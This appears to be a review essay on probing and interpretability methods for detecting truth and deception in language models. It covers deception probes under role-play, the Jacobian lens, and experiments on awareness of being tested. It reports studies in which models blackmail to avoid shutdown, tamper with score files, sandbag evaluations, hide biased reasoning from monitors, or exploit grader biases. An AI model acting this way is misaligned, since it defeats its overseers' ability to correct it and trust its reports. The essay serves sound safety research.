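In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. As Bajwa and Poesio recount, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that such probes could fail on even simple negation. Marks and Tegmark then intervened on truth directions and found that the difference between the average activations for true and false statements had the strongest causal effect on whether the model classified a statement as true.

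*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the choice of layer can cause the failure on negations. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated versions of those statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, ranking false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. Perhaps the early layers represent only whether two names belong together, in which case a probe there would call both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" true.

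Other studies disagree about how serious the problem is. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that negation had no effect on linear or nonlinear probes but hurt a method that relies on the model's own output. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that the language model matters more than the type of probe. The layer matters too, so a negation test is informative only for the model and layer tested.

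A probe can also transfer perfectly to a new topic without having learned the intended concept. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on honest answers and lies about 12 geography facts in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The probe perfectly separated honest answers from lies about science and history, but the prompts followed the same template in every subject, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

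*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests probes more widely, on five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, and several kinds of lying. Linear probes generalized to most of them but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with a user's mistake, and on lies in a setting that reverses what the user expects. The similarity between two probes' directions predicted almost exactly how well one would work on the other's data (R² = 0.98). The paper concludes that some truth directions are general and others apply only to a narrow domain. It also reports that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, moves the model's representation of sycophantic lying further from those of other kinds of falsehood. A probe trained before that stage may need retraining.

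### Deception probes and role-play

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on situations unlike the training data, including ones where the model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. According to Bajwa and Poesio, logistic regression (a linear probe for a yes-or-no label) was best at separating deceptive replies from unrelated text, ahead of both the difference between averages and probes on sparse autoencoder features. The methods were about equally good at separating deceptive replies from honest ones.

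Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, later tested three of these probes and five others on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. For each question, a model answered once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. A language model checked the answers before the first author reviewed them by hand. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted the same model's consistent answer as an ordinary assistant.

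If each answer keeps its own system prompt, a probe can score well just by detecting the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt. They then built three further tests, each of which separates truth from something that usually goes with it:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward false answers, so a false answer becomes the more probable one.
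- In the persona-belief test, the system prompt gives the character a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", without telling the model to express it.
- In the compliance test, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are (13) and [11].

The table gives the AUROC of six probes on Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance.

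| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
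| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same kind of statements, plus orders to give wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Four of the five older probes in the table do well when each answer keeps its own prompt, but two of those four fall below chance when the answers share the same prompt. The only older probe above chance on the compliance test is also the only one that ranks answers backwards on the persona-belief test. Most of the probes were evidently detecting, at least in part, whether an answer followed instructions.

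The last row shows a probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained themselves. They added questions whose system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, so that the false reply is the one that follows instructions. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since they designed its training data to remove these confusions. Its score of 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, because the training data contained no role-played characters. The probe scored at least 0.900 on role-play in all three models.

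But removing the known confusions doesn't remove all of them. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly perfectly on the three special tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. It must have learned something else that correlates with truth, which nobody has identified.

### Why deception is harder to label than a disc

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest to test such a detector. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A model that plays a flat-earther, for example, contradicts its usual answers but may not be deceiving anyone. They argue that this kind of ambiguity is the main obstacle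 to progress.

Deceptive behaviour may be a simple learned response. If researchers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, the model has probably learned to respond to the name, without any aim about what Alice believes. Smith and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a model was trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. The summaries look the same whether the model plans this each time to hide its reasons or has picked up a habit of using harsher words for some applicants.

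A prompt can also change what a model represents as true, rather than cause it to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes a type of lie in which a model chooses a different answer when the user states a harmful intention than it does under neutral conditions. The change in answer is easy to detect, but calling it a lie assumes that the model still represents its neutral answer as correct.

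While the colour of D5 depends only on the moves so far, whether a reply is strategically deceptive depends partly on what the model would do if the listener knew more, were suspicious or had no power over the outcome. Researchers can test some of these alternatives by changing the prompt, but they have to do this for each kind of example, and the results may still fit more than one explanation. Smith and colleagues think workarounds such as detecting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, or taking labels from a model's written reasoning, would help but would not be enough.

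### Long outputs, false alarms and missing weights

A board has one state after each move, but a deceptive reply may contain hundreds of tokens, most of them harmless. Researchers have to combine the activations at all these tokens into one score. Bajwa and Poesio compared three methods: using only the last token, averaging the scores of all tokens, and learning which tokens matter. The third method computes

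score = w·Σ aᵢxᵢ, with aᵢ = softmax(q·xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the activation vector at token i, and training sets both q, which determines the weight of each token, and w, the probe's direction. Averaging is simpler but can dilute the signal. If a probe gives 15 tokens a score of 10 and the other 285 a score of 0, the average is only 0.5. In the high-stakes data, 53% of the tokens were formatting markers that were identical in both classes, so Bajwa and Poesio removed them. They found that the best method depends on the behaviour and the data.

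A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on records of Google's Gemini carrying out tasks with software tools. A linear probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. For a broader set of deceptive behaviours, the detection rate at the 2% threshold was 35.9%. Even at that threshold, a harmless run of 50 turns would set off at least one false alarm about 64% of the time if false alarms were independent.

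The probes also relied on a substitute model. Outsiders can't obtain Gemini's activations, so the study replayed Gemini's records through GLM-4.7-Flash, whose weights are public, and probed that model at layer 27. This can work when the text itself shows the deception, but it can't detect anything that exists only in Gemini's activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that ordinary lie detectors often fail on new types of lie, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't show the lie. Those are the cases where access to a model's weights should help most.

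*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* sets up a way to measure that benefit. At the lowest levels of access, the detector gets only the question and the part of the response an outsider can see. At higher levels, it also gets the activations at one depth, averaged over the response. The transcript is the raw-input baseline, like the list of moves in Othello.

### Directions that detect and directions that steer

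In Othello, one probe direction could both read and change a square. Earlier work on language models suggested that logistic regression gives the better detector and the difference between averages gives the better direction for steering. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose two activations are

h₁ = c + n and h₂ = n,

where c is the behaviour of interest (1 or −1) and n is an unrelated concept with an average of zero. The best classifier uses h₁ − h₂, which equals c exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). The difference between averages is (2, 0). Adding (2, 0) to an example with c = −1 changes c to 1 and leaves n alone. Adding (1, −1) also changes c to 1, but lowers n by 1. The better detector therefore has a side effect when researchers use it to steer.

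Bajwa and Poesio tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 moved the average activation for examples without the behaviour to the average for examples with it. The expected pattern appeared for deception and high-stakes situations but was reversed for sycophancy, partly because of the data. The best layer for steering could be much earlier than the best layer for detection, as in the board games. A direction could also change how the model classified a text without changing the model's own behaviour to match, so researchers need to measure the effect they care about.

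*AxBench* compares steering methods more widely and reports that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of this. They used supervision to select and label the autoencoders' features, and the autoencoders then performed nearly as well on the benchmark as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices. This suggests that the original test often used poorly chosen or poorly labelled features. But relying on supervision gives up some of the appeal of autoencoders, which is that they need no labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also report that the parts of their method based only on interpreting features found features with the causal effects their labels implied.

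### A direction for every word

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use a model's own vocabulary as the list of concepts. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds a direction for each token at each layer. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated important results on other Claude models.

The lens measures how a small change in the activations affects what the model may output later. Let h be the activation vector at some layer and position t, and h_final the vector after the last layer at the same or a later position t′. The matrix of derivatives ∂h_final/∂h, called a Jacobian, gives the size of each effect. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

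J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t].

To read an activation vector, they multiply it by J and then use the model's normal last step to convert the result into scores for tokens:

softmax(W norm(Jh)),

where W is the model's final matrix and norm is its usual rescaling. If J changed nothing, this would be the older method of applying the final matrix directly to a middle layer, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. Averaging over many prompts matters because a direction might lead to a word in one context for reasons peculiar to that context.

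They tested the directions by swapping words inside the model. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks highly in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Let V be a matrix whose columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant". The swap is

c = V⁺h and h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and σ exchanges the two numbers in c. If h contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", then h′ contains 1 and 5, and everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same. The model's answer changes from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

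The model seems to work out the animal first and then use it to find the answer. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the direction for "spider" had just contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these directions matter more than others that represent the same concept. They found directions for concepts without using the lens, and split each into the part that a few word directions can reproduce and the rest. The first part contained only about 6% to 15% of the variation. The table shows how often swapping each part worked in two experiments. In one, the model names an item it has been told to think of, and a swap counts as successful if the new item is among the five most likely words. In the other, the model answers two-step questions,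 and a swap counts only if the predicted answer ranks first.

| What they swapped | Naming an item (%) | Two-step questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88 | 60 |
| The part that word directions reproduce | 59 | 61 |
| The rest | 5 | 28 |
| The rest, with the word directions held fixed | 0 | 6 |

For these tasks, the model mostly uses the small part, so a probe that decodes a concept from the large remainder may be detecting information the model hardly uses.

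A word may also appear in the lens without affecting the model's output on the task. When the model processed a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared regardless of the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the task was to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

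### Awareness of being tested

A model may behave well in a safety test because it has detected the test. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used the lens to look for this in a fictional scenario, where an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. While Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words from the middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the edit.

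| Outcome | No edit | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| The written reasoning calls the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The edit therefore revealed behaviour that the ordinary test had missed. The model still refused in most runs, often because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong, so awareness of the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

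Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, doubts that the experiment isolates awareness. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, he objects that the edit may only stop the model from writing words such as "test". Without those words in its reasoning, the rest of its text may develop differently. Researchers could check this by blocking the words only in the output and leaving the middle layers alone. If blackmail rose just as much, the experiment would provide little evidence about awareness that the model doesn't express.

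Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model was asked to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file containing the system's score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false figures. In an audit of Opus 4.5, the model ignored some invented search results without mentioning them, apparently because it took them for an attempt to slip instructions into its input. The lens showed "fake" and "injection" while the model read them. The lens can thus suggest explanations an auditor might not have considered, but these examples don't establish how often such words appear when nothing is wrong. Nanda expects many false positives, and would use the lens to form hypotheses about a suspicious action and other methods to confirm them.

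The strongest causal evidence concerns training rather than auditing. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it, without interruptions, on tasks where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model left its score at 0.25, so the edit didn't make models more dishonest in general. On a second test, with deceptive roles, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement and also made the original model worse.

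### Replications outside Anthropic

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so other researchers can't repeat these experiments on the same models. It gave Nanda an early draft, and he and two collaborators tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the average Jacobian from 25 short prompts. Their results were mixed:

- Swapping words changed what the model reported thinking of, but only weakly.
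- Telling the model to think about something changed the lens readings with moderate success.
- Experiments on several languages and on misspelled words worked.
- On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so there was no clear sign of a separate first step.
- Experiments on rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

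Nanda is nevertheless convinced by the main claim, that models keep intermediate results in a shared form that many later computations can use. His agreement isn't fully independent evidence, because it rests partly on Anthropic's own experiments. The experiments he lists do not include the one that removes the model's awareness of being tested, whose result matters most for safety evaluations. Hugging Face's blog post *J-Space* also reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model. Repeating the blackmail experiment on an open model, with the output-only control, would be much more informative.

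### What these methods can miss

Probes and edits already provide useful evidence about particular concepts in language models. The swap from "spider" to "ant" tested a specific prediction that could easily have failed. In the reflection experiment, an edit along directions the researchers had identified changed behaviour, while the same edit had no effect on the original model. Probe readings without an edit are weaker evidence, since some probes meant to detect truth detected obedience instead. A reading can still be worth following up when it points to something that isn't in the transcript.

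A negative result is much harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to continue text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in roughly the right places, so it must have kept track of their length, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the length. They warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might likewise leave no trace in the lens. The lens also shows almost nothing in the first third of the layers, and it can only show concepts that have a single token. Nanda found tokens for "what does it mean" when he used the lens on Qwen with ambiguous sentences, but Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases. A model with an English vocabulary may represent the same concept but have no single token for it.

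Researchers can estimate how often a method misses hidden objectives by testing it on models trained to have them. Gurnee and colleagues examined one model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored it, and another inclined to write malicious code. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in the first and "secretly" and "trick" in the second. Nanda cautions that such training may cause a model to represent its narrow subject all the time, which would make the objective easier to find than one that developed in ordinary training. A detection rate measured on these models may therefore be too optimistic.
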